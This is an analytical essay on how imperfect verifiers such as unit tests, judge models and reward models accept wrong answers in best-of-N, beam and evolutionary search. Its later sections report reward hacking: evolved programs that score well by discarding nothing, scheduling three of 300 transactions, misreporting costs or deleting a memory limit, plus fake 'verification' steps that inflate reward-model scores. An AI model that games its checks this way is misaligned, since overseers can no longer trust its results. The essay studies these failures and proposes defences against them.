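Wrong programs from strong models pass a fixed set of tests much more often than wrong programs from weak ones. Stroebl and colleagues noticed this pattern, and Iyengar confirmed it for 17 models on HumanEval. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy as by false positive rate, with a correlation of 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

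The positive-numbers task suggests why. A weak model often makes an obvious mistake, such as keeping the negative numbers, which the tests catch. A strong model rarely makes that mistake, and its wrong programs tend to be nearly right, like the one with the integer bug, so they are more likely to pass incomplete tests.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same difficulty in judge models, using 15 models as both answer-writers and judges on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Judges rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models, but accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. Filtering by a judge therefore tended to help weaker models more. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B.

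Adding a stronger model to a pool can bring in both more correct answers and more wrong answers that pass the verifier. In an invented example, a weak model solves a programming problem in 1% of its drafts and a strong model solves it in 10%. The tests accept every correct program, along with 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's. The system submits one of the passing programs at random.

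| Pool of 16 programs | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the weak model | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| Half from each model | 27% | 72% | 2% |
| All from the strong model | 26% | 74% | under 1% |

Replacing half of the weak model's drafts with the strong model's doubles the chance of a correct submission but more than triples the chance of a wrong one. With the weak model alone, the system would usually report that it had no solution. On an easier problem, the strong model would make few mistakes, so its higher false positive rate would matter much less.

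### Adjusting the threshold for each model

When a verifier gives graded scores, the choice of threshold may explain much of why it accepts a larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models that scored MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With one fixed threshold for both versions, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is about what chance would produce.

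The reward models generally scored the larger model's answers higher than the smaller model's, whether they were right or wrong. Their scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for both models, so a stricter threshold for the larger model removed the difference.

Best-of-N has no threshold, so this adjustment does not carry over automatically. Raising all of one model's scores equally does not change the winner when every candidate comes from that model, but it can in a mixed pool. Suppose a weak model's wrong answers score 0 on average and its correct answers score 1, while a strong model's wrong answers score 1 and its correct answers score 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The weak model's wrong answers then outscore its correct ones 24% of the time, while the strong model's wrong answers outscore the weak model's correct ones 50% of the time.

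Subtracting each model's average score would make the comparison fairer in this respect, but it would also discard the useful information that the strong model is more often right. Setting a separate threshold for each model, as Iyengar did, requires a sample of answers known to be correct. Neither method works with ordinary unit tests, because a program either passes or fails and there is no score to adjust.

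## What happens when the verifier only accepts or rejects?

Unit tests and yes/no judges give every accepted candidate the same score. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, drawing more candidates for a task never lowers the chance of success, although it can with graded scores. The chance of success levels off at a value that depends on how often the candidates are correct, which a more diverse pool can change.

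### Why success levels off

Let p be the chance that a single candidate for a task is correct. A draw produces a correct candidate that the verifier accepts with probability a, and an accepted candidate of either kind with probability s:

a = true positive rate × p

s = a + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Picking at random among the accepted candidates succeeds exactly as often as submitting the first one the verifier accepts, because the order of independent draws carries no information. The first acceptance is a correct candidate on draw one with probability a, on draw two with probability (1 − s)a, and so on. Over N draws these add up to

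S_N = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)·a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, S_N approaches the precision ceiling, a/s. Extra draws make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing candidate is correct. The system may as well stop at its first acceptance. Iyengar found that this used 5–25% less of the budget on CodeContests, with about the same success rate.

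The ceiling hardly matters when N is small. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the false positive rate. If the tests accept one wrong program in 1,000, false acceptances lower the success rate with ten candidates by at most one percentage point, and the main concern is whether the pool contains a correct program.

### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates and 5% of incorrect ones. On an easy task, 30% of the narrow pool's candidates are correct, and new prompts that widen the pool lower this to 15%. On a hard task, none of the narrow pool's candidates are correct, and the new prompts raise this to 1%.

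| | Easy task, narrow pool | Easy task, wider pool | Hard task, narrow pool | Hard task, wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate is correct | 30% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| System submits a correct answer, N = 4 | 70% | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| System submits a correct answer, N = 16 | 89% | 74% | 0% | 10% |
| System submits a wrong answer, N = 16 | 11% | 22% | 56% | 52% |
| Precision ceiling | 89% | 77% | 0% | 16% |

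A more diverse pool hurts on the easy task. The less diverse pool already had plenty of correct candidates, so more diversity mostly adds incorrect ones. Wrong submissions double, even though the verifier is just as likely to reject each incorrect candidate as before.

On the hard task, a more diverse pool helps, even though 84% of the answers accepted from it are wrong, because every answer accepted from the narrow pool is wrong. Widening the pool also slightly lowers the chance of submitting a wrong answer, from 56% to 52%, since a correct candidate sometimes replaces a wrong one. But if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one, the system would do better to leave the hard task unanswered, whichever pool it uses.

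On a benchmark split evenly between these two tasks, the narrow pool leads by 44% to 42% at N = 16. The wider pool overtakes it at N = 25 and ends up ahead by 47% to 45%. Whether the change of prompts appears to help therefore depends on the mix of tasks and on N.

### When the false positive rate changes too

The example assumes that the verifier catches the same share of mistakes in both pools. A wider pool may contain mistakes that are easier or harder to catch, and the effect of this is simplest to see in terms of odds:

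odds that an accepted candidate is correct = odds that any candidate is correct × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The last ratio is 19 here. Lowering the share of correct candidates from 30% to 15% cuts the odds by a factor of 2.4, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2% to keep the ceiling at 89%. If the new candidates hit the verifier's blind spots more often and the false positive rate doubled to 10%, the wider pool's ceilings would be 63% on the easy task and 9% on the hard one.

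Measured false positive rates for code tests fall on both sides of 5%. In a sample of 300 programming problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that an average of 8.27% of wrong solutions passed the original tests, and 2.11% passed once generated tests were added. With these rates in the example, the extra tests would raise the wider pool's ceiling from 67% to 89% on the easy task and from 10% to 31% on the hard one. On the easy task, the wider pool with the extra tests would have a higher ceiling than the narrow pool with the original tests (83%), despite having fewer correct candidates. These figures assume that the true positive rate stays at 95%, which may be optimistic, because on 134 of the 257 problems that received generated tests, the new tests also rejected some solutions that had counted as correct.

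An average false positive rate can be badly misleading, because tests tend to have gaps on some tasks and none on others. Iyengar found that the public CodeContests tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Suppose the false positive rate is 50% on one task in ten and zero on the rest, which averages 5%. Widening then lowers the average ceiling on easy tasks only from 94% to 93%, and raises it on hard tasks from 0 to 90%. Where the tests have no gaps, a correct program is eventually selected even if correct programs are rare, although if 1% of candidates are correct, it takes about 240 to have a 90% chance of finding one that passes. In this model, variety does lasting harm on tasks that have both weak tests and a lower share of correct candidates.

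### Can a weak model catch up by trying again?

Stroebl and colleagues drew attention to this limit in 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by resampling until a candidate passed. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then used the far more extensive tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of the passing programs were correct.

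The share of passing programs that were correct rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For some weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could make them match GPT-4o. Weak tests on some problems caused much of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these problems.

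In a simple model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, resampling raises the success rate from 56% with one attempt to 67% with three, but only to 72% with unlimited attempts, although coverage approaches 100%. The model treats 58% of the problems as easy and 42% as hard, and resampling can raise accuracy to at most 96% on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones. Easy problems usually pass at once, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where most passing programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile in this model but a third is not. In the experiments, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

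They used a fixed temperature of 0.8 and did not test ways of making the samples more diverse. Their limit therefore applies to the distribution of programs each model produced in this setup. A wider distribution would have its own limit, which could be higher or lower.

Their tests were also written by people, and they left open how tests written by models would compare. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tests written by models to choose among 64 programs. It mainly studies misleading statements in prompts but includes ordinary prompts for comparison. With the ordinary prompts, the share of problems solved was 4 to 21 percentage points below coverage in 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap was 11 to 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and only 4 to 5 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. This fits the formula, since a higher share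 of correct candidates raises the ceiling, but the larger model may also have written better tests.

### Which models produce more false positives?

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, while Iyengar measured a lower rate on HumanEval for Vicuna-7B (1.5%) than for the stronger GPT-4o (31%). These findings can both be true because the main results of Stroebl and colleagues concern the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a different measure from Iyengar's.

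A strong model's accepted programs can be more likely to be correct than a weak model's, even when the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose that a weak model is right 5% of the time and a strong one 85%, that the tests accept every correct program, and that the false positive rates are the two that Iyengar measured. If each model writes 1,000 programs, the weak model gets 50 right and 950 wrong. About 14 of the wrong ones pass, making up 22% of its accepted programs. The strong model gets 850 right and 150 wrong. About 46 of the wrong ones pass, making up 5% of its accepted programs.

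People still often confuse the two rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives a "false-positive rate" of 1.85% for its tests, because a review rejected 4 of the 216 program repairs that had passed them. This is the share of accepted repairs that were wrong, and it doesn't measure how many wrong repairs the tests caught. Mixing them up can cause large errors. If a developer mistook the weak model's 22% for its false positive rate, the formula would give a ceiling of 19% instead of 78%.

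### Choosing how strict to be

A developer can also turn a graded verifier into one that accepts or rejects by setting a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one clears the threshold. They proved that each method's accuracy on a given question depends only on the ROC curve and p.

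Rejection sampling with a fixed threshold has an accuracy of exactly a/s and needs 1/s draws on average. In the example above, it needs about 3 draws for the easy task with the narrow pool, 5 with the wider pool, and 17 for the hard task with the wider pool. Raising the threshold moves the verifier towards the corner of the curve where it accepts almost nothing. Accuracy there depends on the curve's slope, which is the ratio of true to false positive rates among the very highest-scoring candidates. A slope of 19 gives the same ceilings as in the example, 89%, 77% and 16%. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling with a rising threshold.

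Adding candidates can lower best-of-N's accuracy only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave, meaning that over some range of scores, a higher score is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. This happens, for example, when the scores of wrong answers have a heavier upper tail than those of correct ones. If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. In tests on GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. Rejection sampling is less convenient, though, because the number of draws varies and they are hard to run in parallel.

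The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts per problem. Iyengar studied a judge model that rated software repairs by an AI agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system threw away correct repairs and had nothing to replace them with. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

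Results at small N reveal little about the ceiling. The accuracy of best-of-2 is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × A

where A is the area under the ROC curve, or the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. That is an average over the whole curve, whereas the limit for large N depends on one corner of it. Dorner and colleagues prove that if best-of-N levels off below 100% with one verifier, then for any N there are others that give almost the same results up to that N but end at 0% or at 100%. In their GSM8K experiment, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well with few candidates, and a gap opened only with more.

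Comparisons between pools at small N are just as unreliable, since new prompts can change both p and the curve.

### Safety filters that feed a reward model

Choosing at random among accepted candidates keeps the risk from false acceptances constant, but many systems instead reject answers that a safety model classifies as harmful and then submit the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choosing by score can make harmful answers common among those submitted, even when the filter lets few through.

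In their simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe candidates that pass are worse on average, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as spread out. If the system chooses randomly among accepted candidates, about 2.5% of submissions are unsafe at any N. If it uses the reward model to choose, the unsafe share rises from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. The filter's precision doesn't change, but it no longer guarantees a minimum quality for submissions.

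A wider pool could have a similar effect at a fixed N if new prompts made the highest-scoring unsafe candidates more common.

The effect was much smaller with real models, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and used a separate classifier to decide which were actually unsafe. When the system submitted the response that the Beaver reward model scored highest, the unsafe share of submissions rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a Skywork reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%. At N = 256, the system lacked a safe response to choose from in only 1.6% of cases, so for most of the unsafe submissions (about 87% with Beaver and 78% with Skywork), an unsafe response had outscored every safe one.

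Software developers could run into the same problem if they chose the fastest program that passes the tests. A program that skips a case the tests don't cover may well be faster than a correct one.

### Accepted mistakes as training data

Developers also sample many solutions, keep those that a verifier accepts and train a model on them. If the verifier accepts a faulty solution, the model is trained to imitate it. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this for mathematics problems, where the verifier checks only the final answer and so accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

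They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, where fewer attempts had produced only rejections. Human experts checked a sample of the accepted solutions and found faults in 28% of those from problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. The success formula predicts this rise, because problems that take many attempts usually have a low p. Two judge models found faults in far fewer solutions, at most 24% even in the last group, so an automatic audit would have understated the fault rate.

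Rao and colleagues varied the number of attempts, not diversity, but a wider pool could bring in the same kind of problem without more attempts. In the earlier example, a task that the narrow pool never solves starts to yield correct solutions once p reaches 1%, but 84% of the solutions the verifier accepts for it are wrong.

Training on more such examples does not always make a model less accurate. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four rounds to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. The model produced a false "0" in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with 16. The model trained with 16 attempts was still more accurate (19.1% against 12.7%), probably because it had about four times as many training examples. With the original reference answers, two attempts gave slightly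 better results than 16 for this model (21.7% against 20.7%) and slightly worse ones for two Qwen3 models.

A wrong answer does more harm when the system submits it than when it is one training example among thousands, where the benefit of the correct examples that come with it may outweigh that harm. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) explores keeping programs that pass most of the tests instead of all of them, so that the training data covers a wider range of solutions.

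## Is variety riskier when search builds on the verifier's own choices?

In best-of-N, the model finishes every candidate before the verifier chooses one, so the verifier's mistakes cannot change the pool. Beam search and evolutionary search score early candidates and build later ones from those that score well. If the verifier makes a mistake, the search can drop a good candidate before the model has finished it, or build many others from a bad one. Variety protects fairly well against the loss of good candidates, but much less against exploits that the search copies and refines.

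### How beam search loses correct answers

Beam search builds solutions one step at a time. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a simple version in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. With a beam of eight, the model writes 64 possible first steps, and the verifier keeps the eight it scores highest. The model then continues each of these in eight ways, and the verifier again keeps eight of the resulting 64. This repeats until the eight solutions are complete.

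Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling of the same number of complete solutions. They used two verifiers, a process reward model and a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. With one solution per method, beam search had much higher coverage, by over 20 percentage points with the process reward model on GSM8K. With 32 solutions, its coverage was lower than that of repeated sampling by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 points on MATH, although it considers eight steps for every one it keeps.

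Beam search fell further behind repeated sampling on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training data. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B. For the last row, Yu and colleagues trained both the language model and the verifiers without level 5 problems.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
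|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

An invented example shows how the better method can change with the number of solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and 5% of independent samples are correct. Beam search succeeds only if at least one viable beginning survives every selection. If that happens 93% of the time at each step with a beam of one and 97% with a beam of 32, beam search succeeds 48% of the time with one solution and 74% with 32. Repeated sampling rises from 5% to 81%, because no early mistake by the verifier can rule out all 32 attempts.

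Yu and colleagues' analysis of failed searches fits this account. They had the model finish each partial solution several times, and counted it as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures where a value model was the verifier, there was a step at which the generating model had written viable partial solutions but the verifier kept none of them. As the number of candidate first steps grew to 256, more problems had at least one that was viable, but the verifiers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

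Beam search can therefore lose variety and spread a verifier's error at the same time. After a few rounds, every candidate may descend from one early step that the verifier overrated, and so share its mistake, whereas independent samples don't build on a shared step. Yu and colleagues also tried selecting candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of being kept. With this method, a viable path survived more often, by about 2 points on GSM8K and by up to 11.8 points on problems of a difficulty level absent from training.

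*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a similar loss in particle filtering, which repeatedly redraws its pool of partial solutions at random, in proportion to their scores. If an imperfect process reward model rates a few partial solutions far above the rest, copies of those few soon fill the pool. A version designed to keep the pool varied did better on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at every pool size tested.

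### When a wider beam still helps

Yu and colleagues' figures measure coverage, so they apply most directly where a proof checker or similarly reliable test makes the final choice. If an imperfect verifier also picks the final answer, repeated sampling may lose some of its advantage. Verifier errors also limit beam search. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a bound on the shortfall with one term for good beginnings the search discards and another for the reward model's errors. The second term does not shrink as the beam widens or the number of candidates grows.

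In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) measured the final accuracy of three language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When a process reward model provided the score, a beam of four was 3.4 to 8.9 points more accurate than a single sample. When the score was the language model's own confidence, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the others. The 5.4-point fall is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

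Their theory predicts that selection stops helping once the number of candidates exceeds

1 + exp( gap² / (2 × error spread²) )

where the gap is the difference in true quality between correct and wrong candidates. This gives about 3 candidates if the gap equals the error spread, and 16 if it is 2.33 times as large. But the theory assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are, so the share of correct candidates falls as the pool grows. If that share stayed constant, the verifier's pick could be worse than a random one only if its errors depended on quality, as when it favours fluent but wrong steps.

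### Going back after a mistake

A search can also recover from the verifier's mistakes by undoing steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) first shows how small errors build up in a search that only moves forward. In one example, the model writes a string of a's, b's and c's, and any string without a c is correct. Suppose the verifier's only error is to rate partial strings that end in "a" 10% too high. Every finished string is still correct, but on average 52.4% of its letters are a's instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, that is about 240 extra a's, compared with a normal variation of about 50, so the search almost never produces a typical string.

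In another example, the verifier recognises good and bad steps, but always one step late, so its scores are useless to a search that can't go back.

The VGB method holds one partial answer at a time. Half of the time it does nothing, which the mathematical guarantee requires. Otherwise it chooses at random between adding a step and deleting the last one. It weights each possible new step by the model's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the longer answer, and it weights deletion by the verifier's score for the current answer.

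If the verifier overrates a partial answer, a search that can backtrack is more likely to enter it but also more likely to back out of it. Suppose two beginnings are equally promising, but the verifier scores one twice as high. A search that only moves forward chooses the overrated beginning twice as often. With backtracking, both beginnings lead to finished answers equally often in the long run, because the two effects cancel.

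This result requires an exact check of finished answers and partial-answer scores that are off by at most a fixed factor. The running time then grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, while sampling whole answers until one passes can take exponentially long. Without an exact final check, VGB still gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, but it no longer produces them in the right proportions. Backtracking can therefore correct errors in the scores for partial answers, but not a final check that accepts wrong answers.

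In a test with strings of matching brackets, no setting of either of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, the gain in variety was negligible, with 37.4% of VGB's correct outputs distinct compared with 37.0% for a search that only moved forward. VGB also usually needed more computation.

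### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary program search improves complete programs by editing them over and over. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe how this works in OpenEvolve, an open-source system:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, favouring high scores and recent additions.
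2. A language model sees the parent and a few other programs, and writes a mutation, which is an edit to the parent's code.
3. The verifier runs the new program and scores it.
4. The archive has a cell for each combination of program length and type of code, and each cell keeps only its highest-scoring program.
5. Several archives evolve separately as "islands" and occasionally copy some of their best programs to a neighbour.

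Cells and islands preserve variety, because a program only has to beat others in its own cell to survive. But the verifier's scores still determine which program wins each cell, which programs are likely to become parents and which one the system returns. Every mutation is also another chance to produce an exploit. If one mutation in 5,000 produces one, a search with 500 mutations has a 10% chance of finding it, and a search with 1,500 has a 26% chance. Once the search finds an exploit with an unbeatable score, it is hard to replace.

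*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of Google DeepMind's evolutionary system AlphaEvolve, calls the choice of verifier critical to the quality of the results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which researchers used a similar archive to search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, with a reward model as the verifier. The mutated prompts became so unusual that the reward model began to classify safe responses as unsafe, and the search then favoured those prompts.

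### Did more varied searches find more exploits?

Poudel and colleagues searched for programs that select which parts of a long text to drop from a language model's working memory. A program's score was the model's accuracy on long-text tasks after the program discarded most of the memory. In four searches, they varied settings that affect diversity, such as the number of islands and the temperature of the model that writes mutations.

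Two of the four searches produced programs that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for a model that discards nothing, because these programs also discarded nothing. The original code sorted the memory entries by importance and returned the last k, but a mutation had deleted the expression that selected those k. The verifier did not check how many entries were returned. With the code repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

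The table adds an earlier, less varied search and a later, longer one.

| Islands | Population | Temperature | Mutations | Exploit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 500 | No |
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 500 | No |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 500 | Yes |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 500 | No |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 500 | Yes |
| 12 | 600 | 0.5 | 1,500 | Yes |

Neither search at a temperature of 0.7 found the exploit, but this is weak evidence that variety was to blame, because each setting was run only once and several settings changed together. If chance alone determined which two of the five shorter searches found the exploit, both would be among the three with higher temperatures 30% of the time. The search with the highest temperature produced mostly poor programs and no reported exploit. The longest search found the exploit at the lowest temperature, although it had three times as many chances to find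 it.

The settings may not have produced much useful variety either. The best programs from all four searches used the same family of signals, and none of the searches reached the better family that Poudel and colleagues found by redesigning the starting program.

In the longest search, the best program after 1,073 mutations was a legitimate one that scored 90.7. At mutation 1,264, an exploit with the deleted expression scored 95.6 and replaced it, and the search did not keep the legitimate program. An archive with many cells offers little protection when an exploit closely resembles a legitimate program, because the two may compete for the same cell.

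### When one exploit fills the archive

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent far more often than others and spread its trick through the population. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found an example in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, which examined 600 searches, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks.

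One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently, and the highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. An archive can therefore look varied even if its best programs differ only in how they are written, as with the renamed variables in the positive-numbers example.

An exploit got the top score in only 3 of the 120 runs on this task. But developers often run a search several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit that outscores everything else, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit 64% of the time. Keeping runs separate stops an exploit from spreading between them, but it can still be selected as the final result. With the method AdaEvolve, the best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling with the same budget. After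 Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, the ratio was 1.02.

Another method, EvoX, had no such winners on this task, but with only three exploits in 120 runs, any given method would have a 29% chance of having none by luck. On Cloudcast, a task that involves planning data transfers between cloud providers, EvoX's top program misreported its costs. The model that writes the programs also matters. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5 mini, all 118 winning programs that Oved and colleagues checked on the scheduling task placed every transaction.

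An archive can also help researchers look for exploits deliberately. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised its score. The archive kept the strongest exploit for each type and size of edit, so the search returned more than one kind of exploit.

The most effective trick against one process reward model was to pad a wrong solution with confident "verification" steps. This raised the average step score in 44 cases, by up to 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a four-step solution averages 0.6, adding four steps that average 0.9 raises the mean to 0.75. The search rewarded only exploits, so the result shows that a varied archive can reveal a verifier's weaknesses, but not how often an ordinary search would find them.

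### Variety of candidates and freedom of action

Some exploits depend more on which code the model can change than on how varied the programs are. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied evolutionary search to ten problems in computer systems. They report that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked sections.

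In Prism, a task that assigns AI models to graphics processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, where the model was supposed to change only the function that finds routes, a full rewrite left out some of the data and cut costs by 90%. These are individual examples from the searches and don't measure how often exploitation occurred.

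Cheng and colleagues link the scope of edits to diversity, since a full rewrite can differ more from its parent. But candidates can be diverse even when there is little they can change. If the memory limit is set in code that the model can't edit, it will apply to every program, however much the programs differ.

One of their experiments increased variety without widening the scope of edits. The task was to reorder the data in a table so that a language model could process it faster. The score never rose above 0.74 when every island started from the same strong program, but one island reached 0.7755 when the islands started from programs with different structures.

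The exploit in Poudel and colleagues' searches illustrates the same distinction. In the four shorter searches, the model could edit both the function that scored memory entries and the one that selected them. In the longest search, markers in the file put the selection function off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them and its default prompt did not mention them. If OpenEvolve had enforced them, the model could have written any scoring rule, and the fixed selection code would still have kept only k entries.

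Restricting edits does not help when the exploit is in the code that the model is supposed to change. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a program had to balance work among the parts of an AI model, and it scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of them. Variety can still increase the risk in such cases, because a search that covers more of the permitted programs may also find more loopholes.

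### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the diversity of an evolving population while keeping a flawed verifier fixed. Oved and colleagues come closest, because they ran each method 40 times against the same verifiers, but the methods differ in many ways besides diversity.

A direct test could vary the number of islands, keep the total number of mutations the same, and count how many runs end in an exploit. But exploits may be rare. If 2.5% of runs normally end in one, a study would need about 900 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At the average token use that Oved and colleagues measured, those runs would take about 4.4 billion tokens per setting.

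The test would need far fewer runs if the verifier had a more obvious flaw. On Prism, 22 of the 120 winning programs in Oved and colleagues' data failed a check on how many requests they had served, and the researchers had to filter them out. If a study left that filter off during the search and used it only to count exploits afterwards, about 90 runs per setting would be enough to detect a doubling.

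## How can a system keep variety and limit exploitation?

Drawing fewer candidates, or more similar ones, would reduce exploitation but also lose the correct answers that variety adds. Most other methods keep the pool as it is and change how the system chooses from it. Some use information beyond the individual scores, such as how many candidates agree, while others put less weight on the highest score. Another option is to improve the verifier itself.

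### Adding up scores across candidates

Li and colleagues found that the wrong solutions with the highest scores usually have rare final answers. Their method, CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing), therefore scores final answers instead of single solutions. It works in up to three rounds:

1. The language model writes 16 solutions, and the system groups them by final answer. If they all agree, it submits that answer.
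2. The system adds up the scores in each group.
3. It takes the best solution from each of the top one or two groups and keeps only the opening steps.
4. The model writes new solutions that continue from these openings. They join the pool, and the system adds up the scores again.

A group's total is the number of solutions in it times their average score. Suppose 10 of 16 solutions reach the correct answer and score 0.6 each, and one reaches a wrong answer and scores 0.95. Best-of-16 submits the wrong answer, but the correct answer has the higher total, 6.0 to 0.95. Choosing by total does harm when the correct answer is rare. If 14 solutions share a wrong answer and score 0.3 each, and two are correct and score 0.9 each, the wrong answer has the higher total, 4.2 to 1.8, although best-of-16 would pick a correct solution.

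The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. Weighted voting adds up scores in the same way as CRISP but draws all its solutions at once.

| Language model and verifier | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Weighted voting | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 57% | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome reward model | 57% | 47% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process reward model | 64% | 61% | 60% | 76% |
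| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome reward model | 64% | 65% | 67% | 70% |

CRISP beat best-of-32 in all four cases, but with Llama and the outcome reward model it did worse than voting without a verifier. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, it averaged 76.8%, compared with 68.6% for weighted voting and 65.2% for best-of-N.

Adding up scores explains only a small part of this. Across two language models, two verifiers and three sets of problems, weighted voting beat best-of-N in five of 12 cases, tied in three and lost in four, with an average gain of 0.7 percentage points. CRISP's larger gains seem to come mostly from reusing opening steps, which makes the later solutions more alike. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points when Li and colleagues removed the grouping by final answer, and by 6 to 9 points when they removed the shared openings. However, they replaced the openings with a search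 that builds solutions step by step, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. As in beam search, an early step that the verifier overrates can also end up in every later solution.

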